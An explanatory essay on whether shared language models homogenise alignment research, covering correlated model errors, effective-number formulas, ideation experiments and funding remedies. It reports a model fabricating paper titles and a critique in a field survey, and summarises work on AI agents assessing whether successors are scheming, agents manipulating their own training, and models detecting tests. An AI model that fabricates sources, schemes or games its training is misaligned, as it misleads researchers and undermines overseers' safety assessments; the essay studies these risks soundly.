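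Arb Research's team used language models to filter and sort more than 3,000 links for its 2025 survey of the alignment field, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety. The survey reports that the models systematically left out relevant work, so people went through the links again. The team also asked AI to redo the list of research agendas based on the papers, but the results "weren't very good".

Some errors still got into Arb Research's survey. Someone from AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, reported in a comment that the entry on neglected approaches listed three of the company's works with correct links but invented titles, along with a critique that didn't seem to exist. The commenter blamed a language model, which is plausible because the survey team had used models to extract details from pages. Such errors are harder to catch in descriptions of small agendas,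 because few readers know the work well enough to notice.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* found organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then checked their websites. One commenter thought the list still missed dozens of organisations, and another recommended looking at Chinese research institutes. A search without AI might well have missed the same ones.

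Both cases involved models from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The tests were also harder than giving one researcher a useful lead, since a model that misses half of a neighbouring field can still mention a paper that changes somebody's project.

### How groups can broaden while the field narrows

Suppose five groups each pursue three ideas that nobody else is pursuing, for a total of 15. A model then shows every group the same five ideas from outside the field. The new total depends on which ideas the groups take up and which they drop.

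| What each group does | Its own ideas that it keeps | Different outside ideas across the field | Total ideas in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the suggestions | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Swaps two ideas for the same two suggestions | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Swaps one idea for a different suggestion from everyone else's | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Adds a different suggestion from everyone else's and drops nothing | 3 | 5 | 20 |

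In the second row, the field has lost more than half of its ideas. A survey of individual groups would still give encouraging results, because two thirds of each group's work now comes from outside its own tradition.

If each group drops d of its own ideas and the groups together take up u different suggestions, the field pursues 15 − 5d + u ideas. It gains variety only if u is greater than 5d. Since the model offers only five suggestions, the groups would have to drop fewer than one idea each on average. They could swap more ideas without reducing variety if the model offered a longer list or gave each group a different one.

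The last row also has a drawback, because each group now divides its time among four ideas instead of three, and an idea that needs a minimum amount of work may get too little. Defenders can reply that AI also speeds up the work, so groups may be able to add a project without dropping one.

The example also assumes that the groups had nothing in common at the start, but they may have a lot in common if Transformer is right about alignment. Suppose all five groups are pursuing the same three ideas. If each group replaces the same idea with a different suggestion, the field goes from three ideas to seven. When every group's ideas were unique, replacing one idea per group left the total unchanged. Models are therefore more likely to add variety to a uniform field than to a varied one, provided they don't give everyone the same suggestion.

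Alignment has both crowded and sparsely staffed research areas. Hundreds of people in iterative alignment use related methods, so if one of them took up an outside idea, others would probably still be doing the work it displaced. But if the three people on the learning-theoretic agenda dropped one of their questions for a popular suggestion, nobody might be left working on that question.

### From seeing an idea to working on it

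A researcher can have access to an idea without taking it up. They can see it, read about it, cite it, try it for a week or move a whole team onto it, and each step takes more effort than the one before. Kusumegi and colleagues have evidence about reading and citing. A citation is weak evidence of uptake, because authors can add one in a minute without changing anything else in the paper. Scientists also prefer ideas like their own, which is another reason to expect many outside ideas to get no further than a citation.

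Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how much people borrowed from AI examples by comparing each person's answer with the most similar AI example they had seen. When participants knew which examples came from AI, they seemed to borrow more from them for the harder objects, though this finding rests on only five objects. If researchers behave the same way, they will borrow most where they are most stuck. In alignment, that might be on the foundational questions, where models' answers are hardest to check.

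Researchers could run an experiment to test whether exposure to ideas from other communities changes what alignment researchers work on. They would record the current projects and plans of many teams, then randomly assign each team to receive one of three kinds of monthly suggestions. The first group would get a model's suggestions of ideas from other communities, matched to their problem. The second would get a model's suggestions from their own community, to test whether any suggestions would have the same effect. The third would get outside ideas from human experts, to test whether the model adds anything that a well-read colleague could not. Whole teams would be assigned together because colleagues pass suggestions on.

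A year later, judges who didn't know which suggestions a team had received would compare its experiments, hours and spending with its original plans. They would also count how many different directions the teams in each condition were pursuing in total. Without that count, researchers could mistake the outcome in the second row of the table for a success. A change that lasted beyond the first few weeks would be much stronger evidence than a brief rise in curiosity.

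An easier first test could reuse existing data. Roytburg and Miller's dataset covers papers from 2020 to 2025, so someone could check whether collaboration between safety and ethics researchers became more common after chatbots arrived. But collaboration could fall even as more ideas spread between the fields, because a safety researcher who can ask a model about participatory design may no longer look for a co-author who knows it. The test would therefore also need to examine the papers' text to see whether safety researchers had started to use methods from ethics, and not just cite them.

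Either test could miss changes in the smallest agendas, which barely affect an average. It would also make sense to follow those agendas directly, count the people who join them, and ask the newcomers where they first came across the idea.

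## Is agreement reached through shared models evidence that a direction is right?

When researchers agree because they followed the same model's recommendation, their agreement is evidence that the direction is right, but often not much more than the recommendation alone. A case from before chatbots provides an example of stronger agreement.

John Wentworth, who later wrote the streetlight essay, said in a 2022 interview (AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*) that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano were all working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where people's concepts of the world come from. Wentworth called this "convergent evolution", the biologist's term for unrelated species developing similar features, because the three "came from extremely different directions". He came to the problem through biology and economics, where the same obstacles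 had already turned up.

### Why the route matters

Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of being sound, and a researcher starting from scratch has a 30% chance of choosing it if it is sound and a 10% chance if it isn't. If one researcher chooses it, the odds that it is sound triple, and the chance rises to 25%. If three researchers choose it independently, the odds triple three times, and the chance rises to 75%. But if all three followed one adviser who is no more reliable than they are, only one independent choice was made, and the chance is still 25%. If the adviser would have suggested the agenda whether or not it was sound, the researchers' agreement is not evidence that it is.

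Even without AI, people can fail to reach their conclusions independently. Wentworth had read the Sequences, a long series of essays popular in the alignment community. He had also followed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked, for years and attended its 2019 summer fellows programme. Wentworth acknowledged this exposure, but replied that many people with the same background, including MIRI employees, had not reached similar views. So the exposure wasn't enough by itself to produce agreement, but it may have contributed.

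Selection is another problem, because anyone who searches a whole field for three people who agree will probably find them. Wentworth also thinks that people's views converge the longer they stay in the field, and that most of those who disagree haven't thought the problem through far enough yet. That may be true, but people who disagree may also leave, which would make the remaining researchers' views look more alike even if nobody had changed their mind.

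The three had also agreed only on which question to ask. *Natural Abstractions*, a later review of Wentworth's agenda, criticises the agenda's progress, relevance to alignment and research methods.

A shared model adds a common cause of agreement at the last step, when researchers choose a problem. Three researchers might come to alignment from biology, economics and mathematics, but each ask the same model which problem to work on. Their different backgrounds would make any agreement look independent, even though those backgrounds might have had little to do with the choice.

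### How many opinions are there really?

Most cases lie between three separate discoveries and one adviser with three followers. Survey statisticians have a formula for them, which *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. If the errors of n people have an average correlation of r, their average opinion is as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

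effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In Bao and colleagues' simulation, correlation between errors multiplies the variance of the average error by 1 + (n − 1)r, because errors that point the same way don't cancel. Here n is the number of errors averaged and r is the correlation between each pair.

If any two researchers' errors have a correlation of r = 0.05, 100 researchers provide about as much evidence as 17 independent ones. At r = 0.2, they provide about as much as five. Two people whose errors correlated at 0.05 would seem entirely independent to anyone who knew them, yet across 100 people that correlation removes five sixths of the independent information. Adding researchers hardly helps, because the effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/r, which is 20 when r = 0.05 and five when r = 0.2.

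The formula assumes that everyone is about equally reliable and that every pair has roughly the same correlation. In real groups, the correlations can be clustered. Suppose 100 researchers use five unrelated models, 20 to a model, and copy their model's answers. The average correlation is 0.19 and the effective number is exactly five, almost the same as when everyone shares a weak common leaning. But an outsider could learn everything these researchers have to offer by asking one person from each bloc, while no choice of five people would be enough if the group shared a weak common leaning instead.

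The effective number also leaves out any bias that everyone shares, which Bao and colleagues counted separately. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, add that the number doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. However, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for votes: if all pairs of models are equally correlated, adding models need not bring the chance of error down to zero.

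Finally, r is the correlation between people's errors, not between their opinions. Researchers who agree because they are all correct have no errors to correlate. Calculating r therefore requires knowing the right answers. Nobody knows them for research agendas, so the values 0.05 and 0.2 are only illustrations.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply the problem to research done by AI agents. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents gathers evidence about whether the next is safe, and people or agents combine that evidence into an overall safety assessment. The assessment is an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. They assume for the sake of argument that the agents doing the research are honest.

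Reviewers may miss errors in some of the papers, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment can go wrong even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty. In their example, an agent writes ten papers that each suggest its successor is safe, and all ten rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident that the successor is safe.

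An invented example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the successor is scheming. Each paper is certain to look reassuring if the successor is safe, and has a 50% chance of looking reassuring if it is scheming. Ten independent reassuring papers would reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose the papers share a theory that has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, all ten will look reassuring even if the successor is scheming. The ten papers then reduce the chance of scheming only to about 17%. Ten more papers that assume the theory would leave that chance almost unchanged, while one equally good paper that doesn't assume the theory would reduce it to about 9%.

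Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of correlated uncertainty: agents share weights, architectures, training data and training pressures; human reviewers share biases; and research projects share assumptions and methods. A group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. The dependence can also change suddenly, for instance if a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, which would undermine every paper that had ruled this out.

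The correlation between agents is new, but human fields have made large shared errors before. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible aether. The Michelson–Morley experiment and then special relativity forced physicists to give up the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a shared error, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

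Part of this argument is mathematical and hard to dispute, since ignoring positive correlation produces overconfidence. The claim that agents' research is more correlated than people's is a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues did not measure either correlation, and they say in their abstract only that shared training "may" have this effect. Arcadia Impact's reruns, in which two teams of agents picked the same unusual statistic, fit the prediction but are too few to establish it.

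### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Several teams have measured correlated errors on tasks with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Random guessing is a low baseline, because anyone who half-knows the subject will find some wrong answers more plausible than others.

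Other teams report correlations that fit the formula directly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hossain and colleagues asked models which of two chatbot answers was better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates.

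| Models and task | Opinions | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choosing the better answer | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Small models, rough estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Nine models from seven families, comparing sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each, choosing the better answer | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

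The forecasting figure probably exaggerates how alike the models' reasoning is. If an event that everyone sensibly rated at 20% happens, every forecaster errs in the same direction. But this also affects human forecasters, and Spiro cites earlier work that puts the correlation between their errors at only 0.1 to 0.3.

Using models from several companies does little to make their errors independent. In Kohli's test, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable.

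Kohli also estimated that panels of people kept about twice as much independence as the models, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8. That comparison favours people somewhat, because an answer counted as right if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, even if most of them had made the same mistake.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. So on about one question in seven, the majority vote was wrong even though some model was right. Critics fear something similar will happen to unconventional agendas.

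Models don't always fail on the same questions, though. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models in eight settings on 2,925 questions. About half of the questions led to a failure in at least one setting, but only ten did so in all eight.

These are models' errors, and researchers add their own judgement. Suppose a fifth of the variance in each researcher's error comes from the model they consult and the rest is personal. If all 100 use the same model, r is 0.2 and the effective number is about five. If each used a different model, with the models' errors correlated at 0.56, r would fall to 0.11 and the effective number would rise to about eight. Getting researchers to rely less on any model would help more than giving each of them a different one. If the model's share of the variance fell from a fifth to a twentieth, the effective number would be 17 even if everyone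 used the same model.

### Have models simply absorbed the evidence?

Models may agree because they were trained on the same literature and reached the right conclusions from it. On tasks with clear answers, this is often true. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 63% when any of them disagreed. Their agreement was evidence that they were right, but much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges of the same quality, who would almost never be unanimously wrong.

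*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives the defenders better support. It found that agreement between different models can identify correct solutions better than models trained specifically to grade reasoning step by step. But agreement can also mislead. In one chemistry problem, all four models gave the energy of a reaction per mole, when the reference answer was per gram. Their chemistry was right, but they shared an assumption about which units the question called for. Disputes in alignment are often about what the question is asking for.

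Hossain and colleagues show that highly correlated judges can still be good ones. On general questions, a vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time. Adding other models from Google and five small open ones more than doubled the effective number of judges, but accuracy fell slightly to 91.5%. On a safety dataset, however, voting did not improve accuracy. The three leading models were right 71% of the time on average, and their vote was right 68% of the time.

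Models also absorb people's leanings along with the evidence. Baig and colleagues showed models examples of safety researchers' preferences between proposals, and the models often resorted to checking which techniques particular researchers liked. Spiro compared how much models and people overestimated the chances of events in five subject areas. For questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns correlated at 0.87, which suggests that the models learned some biases people already had. This result is weak because it rests on only five subject areas, but if it is right, a researcher's hunch may match a model's advice because both reflect the same human mistake.

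Even a model that has weighed the evidence correctly gives only one assessment. If its recommendation depends on ten good papers, a hundred researchers who follow it are still relying on ten papers. Someone who has already read those papers shouldn't count the recommendation, or the researchers' agreement with it, as further evidence.

### Checks that could tell evidence from a shared prior

The most direct way to check whether a shared model caused researchers to agree is to withhold it from some of them. Newcomers could get the same reading list and choose a direction, with a random half working without AI. That half would also need to avoid recent papers and colleagues that had passed on the model's suggestions. If both halves favoured the same direction equally often, the model probably didn't cause their agreement. But if only the half with the model agreed, the model could have misled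 them or helped them see what the reading list showed. Researchers would still have to find out whether the direction was any good.

Changing the model is easier but less informative, since leading models share so many errors. Rewording the question is even less informative. Kohli's effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when the wording, option order or randomness of the answers changed, and it fell to 1.94 when the models reasoned step by step. Smaller open models are more promising as a comparison, because their errors correlated with those of leading models at only 0.07 in Hossain and colleagues' tests. They are also less accurate, so a disagreement would be a reason to recheck the direction rather than switch to another.

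Experimenters could also vary the evidence by giving a model two summaries of unpublished experiments that differ only in whether a key result was positive or negative. If the model makes the same recommendation in both cases, that recommendation probably comes from a shared prior. The results would have to be unpublished because a model might recognise a famous result and ignore the altered version.

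*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a study of AI systems that settle prediction markets, makes a related distinction between errors models make because they never received the evidence and errors they make because they all misread the evidence they had. Supplying a missing paper should correct the first kind of error but not the second.

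Hossain and colleagues recommend testing models on a small set of cases with trusted answers, which exposes the mistakes they share. Alignment has few such cases, but Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. The question about sparse features that Google DeepMind's team got wrong would have been suitable. Researchers could put such questions to several models, and to people who hadn't consulted them, before the answers are public. If the models made the same mistake while the people made different ones, that would be good evidence that the models share a prior.

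Forecasts also make it possible to separate movement towards the truth from movement towards the model. Spiro took 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, and fitted

change in forecast = a + b × (outcome − old forecast) + c × (models' forecast − old forecast)

Here b measures how far people moved towards what actually happened, and c measures any extra pull towards the models. People's forecasts moved in the models' direction, but once Spiro accounted for the outcomes, c was only 0.023, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is mildly reassuring, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and they comfortably beat all three models. Spiro proposes a stronger test that would randomly give some forecasters AI help and others none.

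Alignment researchers could use the same method by writing down forecasts before and after they consult a model. They might forecast, for example, whether a training method that reduces deception in a small model will still work in one ten times larger.

Models' research taste has to be tested against an outcome that their advice can't bring about. *TastyBench* asks models to rank 38 papers on reinforcement learning, then compares the ranking with how quickly the papers gathered citations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with citation speed. Citations were a reasonable measure for papers from early 2024. But if researchers now choose topics by asking models, the papers that models favour will attract citations partly because of that advice, and the models will appear to have good taste even if they don't.

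Experimental results are safer evidence than agreement, when an agenda has them. Interpretability researchers can forecast whether a detector will work on a new model and find out within months, but agent foundations has no comparable test.

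## Does the effect depend on how researchers use the models?

In experiments, people's ideas grow more alike when they start from a model's suggestions, but much less so when they form an idea alone first and then ask a model for help. Most of these experiments used short creative tasks, so they are better evidence about which order preserves more variety than about how much variety a research field would gain.

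### Thinking before asking

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked alone, some saw five AI metaphors first, and others wrote their own metaphor and then got AI help explaining it. Among native English speakers, a metaphor's average similarity to the rest of its pool was 0.421 without AI, 0.457 when people saw AI metaphors first, and 0.426 when AI only helped with the explanation. The first and last figures are statistically indistinguishable.

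The explanations did converge, however. When Dong and Yakura measured metaphors and explanations together, both groups with AI help were more uniform than the group without it. An unusual alignment question could lose its framing in the same way if a model wrote it up.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for ideas to support a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write at least three ideas first. The wording of the second group's ideas overlapped less with the model's (0.65 against 0.90), though some of that difference was inevitable because they wrote their first three ideas before seeing any of the model's. The second group also came up with more ideas, but took about 24% longer. The range of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups.

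A larger experiment seems to favour early access. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, gave 148 three-person teams 15 minutes to search for product ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 for a final check. Experts rated the proposals 4.88 on average when teams had a model during the search, 4.52 when they had it during selection, and 4.39 when they never had it. Teams with late access used the model to search for more ideas. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but their proposals were not detectably better.

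But early access also led teams to think of fewer ideas themselves. That number fell from 3.9 to 1.3, even though these teams had written down about 20 ideas by the end of the search, compared with four for teams without AI. The ratings don't show whether different teams ended up with similar products. The model also had different instructions at each stage, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

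Huang and colleagues argue that AI ideas help if they arrive while people are still comparing options. The other experiments are compatible with this, since people who thought on their own first still consulted the model before committing to anything. A researcher could sensibly write down a few directions alone, then ask a model for more before choosing.

### The model as critic

The kind of help people ask for once they have an idea also matters. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) had 486 people invent new uses for car sensors. Some then had a model rewrite their idea, while others got questions from the model and did the rewriting themselves.

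Experts rated the quality of ideas at 3.11 on average when a model rewrote them, 2.96 when it asked questions about them, and 2.68 when people worked without AI. On a measure where higher scores mean more variety, the rewritten ideas scored 0.309, those developed through questions 0.379, and the unaided ones 0.343. In a sample of conversations, 90% of people accepted the model's rewrite without adding anything. Answering questions took more effort but could lead people to new ideas. One person who had suggested using a car's cameras for video calls learned from the model that the cameras work in the dark, and turned the idea into a security system.

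A second experiment, with 640 people and a product-design task, only partly replicated this result. Questioning again produced more variety than a single rewrite, but not significantly more than rewriting in several steps, and less than an ordinary chatbot. Questioning also improved quality again, which the ordinary chatbot did not do in either experiment.

Researchers may also be more likely to keep an unusual framing when a model responds with questions instead of rewrites. The researcher whose question about goals turned into a coin-collecting benchmark might have kept the original question if the model had responded with "What makes two goals the same?"

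### The model as guide to the literature

Researchers can also give a model papers and ask it what to do next. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) collected 45,000 AI-written ideas on 15 machine-learning topics, one of which included alignment and safety. They gave the models either the titles and abstracts of eight papers or no papers.

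Ideas generated from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas generated without papers. But when Wang and colleagues pooled ideas generated from different sets of papers, four of the five ways of choosing papers increased variety by 10.2% to 18.1%. Average quality and novelty changed little. A lab should therefore expect narrower suggestions if its members all upload the same reading list, but may get broader ones if they upload different lists.

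This benefit may be temporary. In the 2026 versions of the same model families, adding papers no longer increased variety on average, mainly because the newer models gave more varied ideas without them. The order of the papers also mattered. The first of the eight accounted for 22% to 35% of the measured influence on an idea, compared with 12.5% if all eight had equal influence. Putting a neglected paper first would probably increase its influence on the model's ideas.

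None of the five methods deliberately looked for neglected papers, so it is still unknown whether that would help. In their survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) warn that retrieval can pull ideas towards topics that already have many papers. Systems that follow links between concepts in different fields look more promising. One scored 3.83 for novelty, compared with 2.44 for a model without such help.

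Giving a model well-chosen papers to read may not change the kind of idea it proposes. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave models the prior work behind published papers and compared their ideas with the papers themselves. The models' ideas mostly bridged or combined existing lines of work, while the human-written papers covered a wider range of gaps and contributions. A model given a neglected paper on agent foundations may well suggest combining it with something popular.

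### The model as experimenter

A person can still choose the question when agents run the experiments. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for ideas for new student products. Its ideas were more varied when it worked on problems that students had identified than when it chose the problems itself.

There is less evidence about variety in the experiments themselves. Different starting points helped Anthropic's agents in April 2026 but made no lasting difference in August. In *Heuresis*, a study of research agents cited by Wang and colleagues, changing how the agents searched affected quality, variety and novelty, but never improved the best available trade-off between quality and novelty. People who want agents to pursue a wider range of agendas will probably have to give them different questions, not just different ways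 to search.

### Prompts, personas and several models

Terwiesch and colleagues also tested several technical remedies. They scored pools of 100 ideas by how dissimilar the ideas were on average.

| Where the 100 ideas came from | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| The most varied single model (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.756 |
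| GPT-4o with problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o told to draft ideas and then diversify them | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o with a new session for each idea | 0.452 |

The bottom row comes closest to how a field uses models. In one long session, a model can avoid repeating its earlier ideas because they are in its context, but a hundred researchers who each ask for one idea all get first answers. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model kept adding the same few features, such as a scent.

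Pooling four models produced nearly as much variety as the students did, but hardly more than the most varied model alone. Its main benefit may be to reduce the risk of relying on a model with little variety. The least varied model, o3-mini, scored 0.495 and repeatedly suggested desk organisers.

The evidence on personas conflicts. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked people and GPT-4o for fitness product ideas, then sorted the ideas by market, customer need and type of product. Ninety-nine people covered 208 combinations of the three, while 99 plain GPT-4o sessions covered 89. Sessions with random personas, such as an award-winning ink chemist, also covered 208, and those with personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs covered 164. When the model also had to draft short titles and make them different before writing full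 ideas, the sessions with random personas covered more combinations than the people did.

Dong and Yakura gave models personas based on actual traits of the study's human writers, such as age, education and first language. Every simulated pool was more uniform than every human one, and the most varied had about 75% of the variety of people working without AI. The tasks and measures differed, but the personas may matter too. An ink chemist persona probably gives a model more unusual material than an age and a level of education do.

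A newer model also needed more help to produce varied ideas. Deng and colleagues found that the first ideas of groups of ten covered 14.3 categories for people, 8.7 for GPT-4o without personas and 4.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, the open models that Wang and colleagues tested became more varied, on average, without papers.

With verbalized sampling, another popular technique, researchers ask a model for several answers and the probability of each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as or worse than just asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the simple request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports that diversity prompts worked poorly in a system that retrieves documents.

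### Training for variety

Developers could also change what training rewards. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that favours good but rare answers, and another that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. According to Shahhosseini and colleagues, such methods work well for storytelling but carry over poorly to science, where a surprising idea also has to be sound.

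*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) instead restores some of a trained model's layers to their state before post-training. In tests on open-ended questions, this method produced more varied answers than the alternatives in all three model families and kept precision high. The method requires access to the model's weights, so users of a closed commercial model would need its developer to apply it.

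### Is the extra variety useful?

Some variety is only noise. When Dong and Yakura raised the randomness of a small model's answers to the maximum, the answers became more varied, but one word in seven was gibberish. A varied set of human ideas can also include many weak ones. Terwiesch and colleagues found that the further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less likely customers were to want the product. Yet people and AI produced the same number of ideas that scored high on both novelty and customer interest.

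The benefit of varied ideas depends on whether researchers can pick out the good ones. Suppose one set contains ten ideas worth 5 points each, and a more varied set contains nine worth 3 and one worth 10. A researcher who always recognizes the best idea gets 10 from the varied set, but one who picks at random gets 3.7 on average and would do better with the uniform set. The varied set is better on average only if the researcher finds the best idea more than about 29% of the time.

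Varied suggestions should therefore help most with problems like choosing a training method, where researchers can test the ideas and drop the ones that fail. When researchers are choosing between agendas, a few unusual directions with people who can defend them are probably more useful than a long list of strange ideas from a model.

### Cyborgism

Before AI agents could do much research, some alignment researchers proposed a way of using models that left judgement to humans. Nicholas Kees and a researcher known as Janus coined the term "cyborgism" for this approach in 2023. Researchers would use language models, especially base models, to extend their own thinking. They would steer a model through many possible continuations of a text, follow the interesting ones and decide what they were worth. An introduction from the same year, *the compleat cybornaut*, explains that people would keep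 control of the dangerous parts of AI, above all agency.

Base models made sense as a source of variety because they can give unusual answers that post-trained models rarely do. But if the human is the slow part of the system, fully automated agents will eventually outcompete it. Supporters of the proposal accepted this but thought it worth building tools that kept people involved for as long as possible.

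Participants in two training programmes for safety researchers, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, worked on cyborgism in 2023. Since then, much of the effort to speed up alignment research has gone into the autonomous agents that the proposal warned against, and post-training has made skilful prompting less necessary for ordinary work. A small community still explores models in this way, but people in alignment disagree about its results. Admirers credit it with insight into how models behave, including when the models detect a test. Sceptics ask what better software, art or research it has produced. The experiments on thinking before using AI support the part of cyborgism that keeps people in charge of the ideas, but none tested its method of steering base models.

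### Reserving money for unconventional agendas

Better habits won't help an agenda that has no money, but a funder could set aside a share of its budget for agendas that few people work on. In the earlier example with two agendas, suppose all 100 researchers are on A and a funder moves ten to B. The field's chance of success rises from 0.50 to 0.57 if the work is fairly easy (k = 20), but falls slightly, from 0.197 to 0.191, if it is hard (k = 200).

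Supporting weak ideas also does little harm when A is crowded. If B had only a 2% chance of being sound instead of 20%, moving ten people to it would still slightly raise the chance of success in the easy case, but would lower it from 0.197 to 0.182 in the hard case. The reserve is a good bet if popular agendas have more people than they can use, and a worse one if skilled researchers are scarce.

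The funder also has to decide which projects qualify. A rule based on how many people work on an agenda is easier to apply than one based on novelty, which models assess poorly. But applicants could rename ordinary projects to fit, and an agenda may have few researchers because people tried it and it failed. The funder could ask applicants which mainstream assumption they reject and what result would make them stop. It should also avoid using one model to score every proposal.

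### Researchers who avoid models

In 2026, people in alignment discussed a more drastic remedy, a reserve of safety researchers who do not talk to models. The discussion concerned a respected researcher who had become much more optimistic about alignment, apparently in large part through thousands of hours of conversation with models. Others found it hard to tell whether the conversations had revealed something important or misled the researcher, who also recommended a reserve.

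Even a small reserve of researchers who avoid models could be useful if their errors were more independent. At a correlation of 0.2 between errors, the illustrative figure used earlier, 100 researchers who share a model count for about five independent ones. Ten who avoid models would count for about seven if their errors had a correlation of only 0.05.

Researchers in the reserve, who wouldn't use models, would work more slowly. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that AI makes research there about 1.7 times as fast. If that held for alignment, each member of the reserve would do about 40% less work than colleagues who use models. They would also have to avoid picking up opinions that came from models through other people's papers, and might misunderstand systems they never use. Volunteers would probably be sceptical of AI from the start, so their disagreement with colleagues wouldn't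 show that models had influenced anyone. Random assignment would solve this, but few researchers would agree to it.

A milder version would let members use models for code but not for choosing problems or judging arguments. That would keep most of the speed and much of the independence where it matters most, though members can also pick up a model's opinions while discussing code with it.

### Who would pay for variety?

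Individual researchers have little reason to use the models in ways that preserve diversity. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, readers rated metaphors as more apt when the writers had started from AI suggestions, but the metaphors also became more similar to each other. Deng and colleagues describe this as a "tragedy of the commons". Grant applicants may face the same incentive, since NIH proposals with more AI involvement were somewhat more likely to be funded.

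AI companies could make their models' suggestions more varied, but most customers want a reliable answer, and a lab racing its competitors will be reluctant to slow its own staff down. A philanthropic or public funder that cares about the whole field has more to gain, because it benefits if any agenda succeeds. It could pay for a reserve directly, or judge researchers in small agendas over longer periods so that they don't have to match the output of people whose work AI agents can do.

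Researchers don't need such a sponsor to think for themselves first. Before opening a chat, a researcher can spend an hour writing down a question, a few possible directions and the preferred one. Comparing these notes with the later plan would also show whether the model had changed it.
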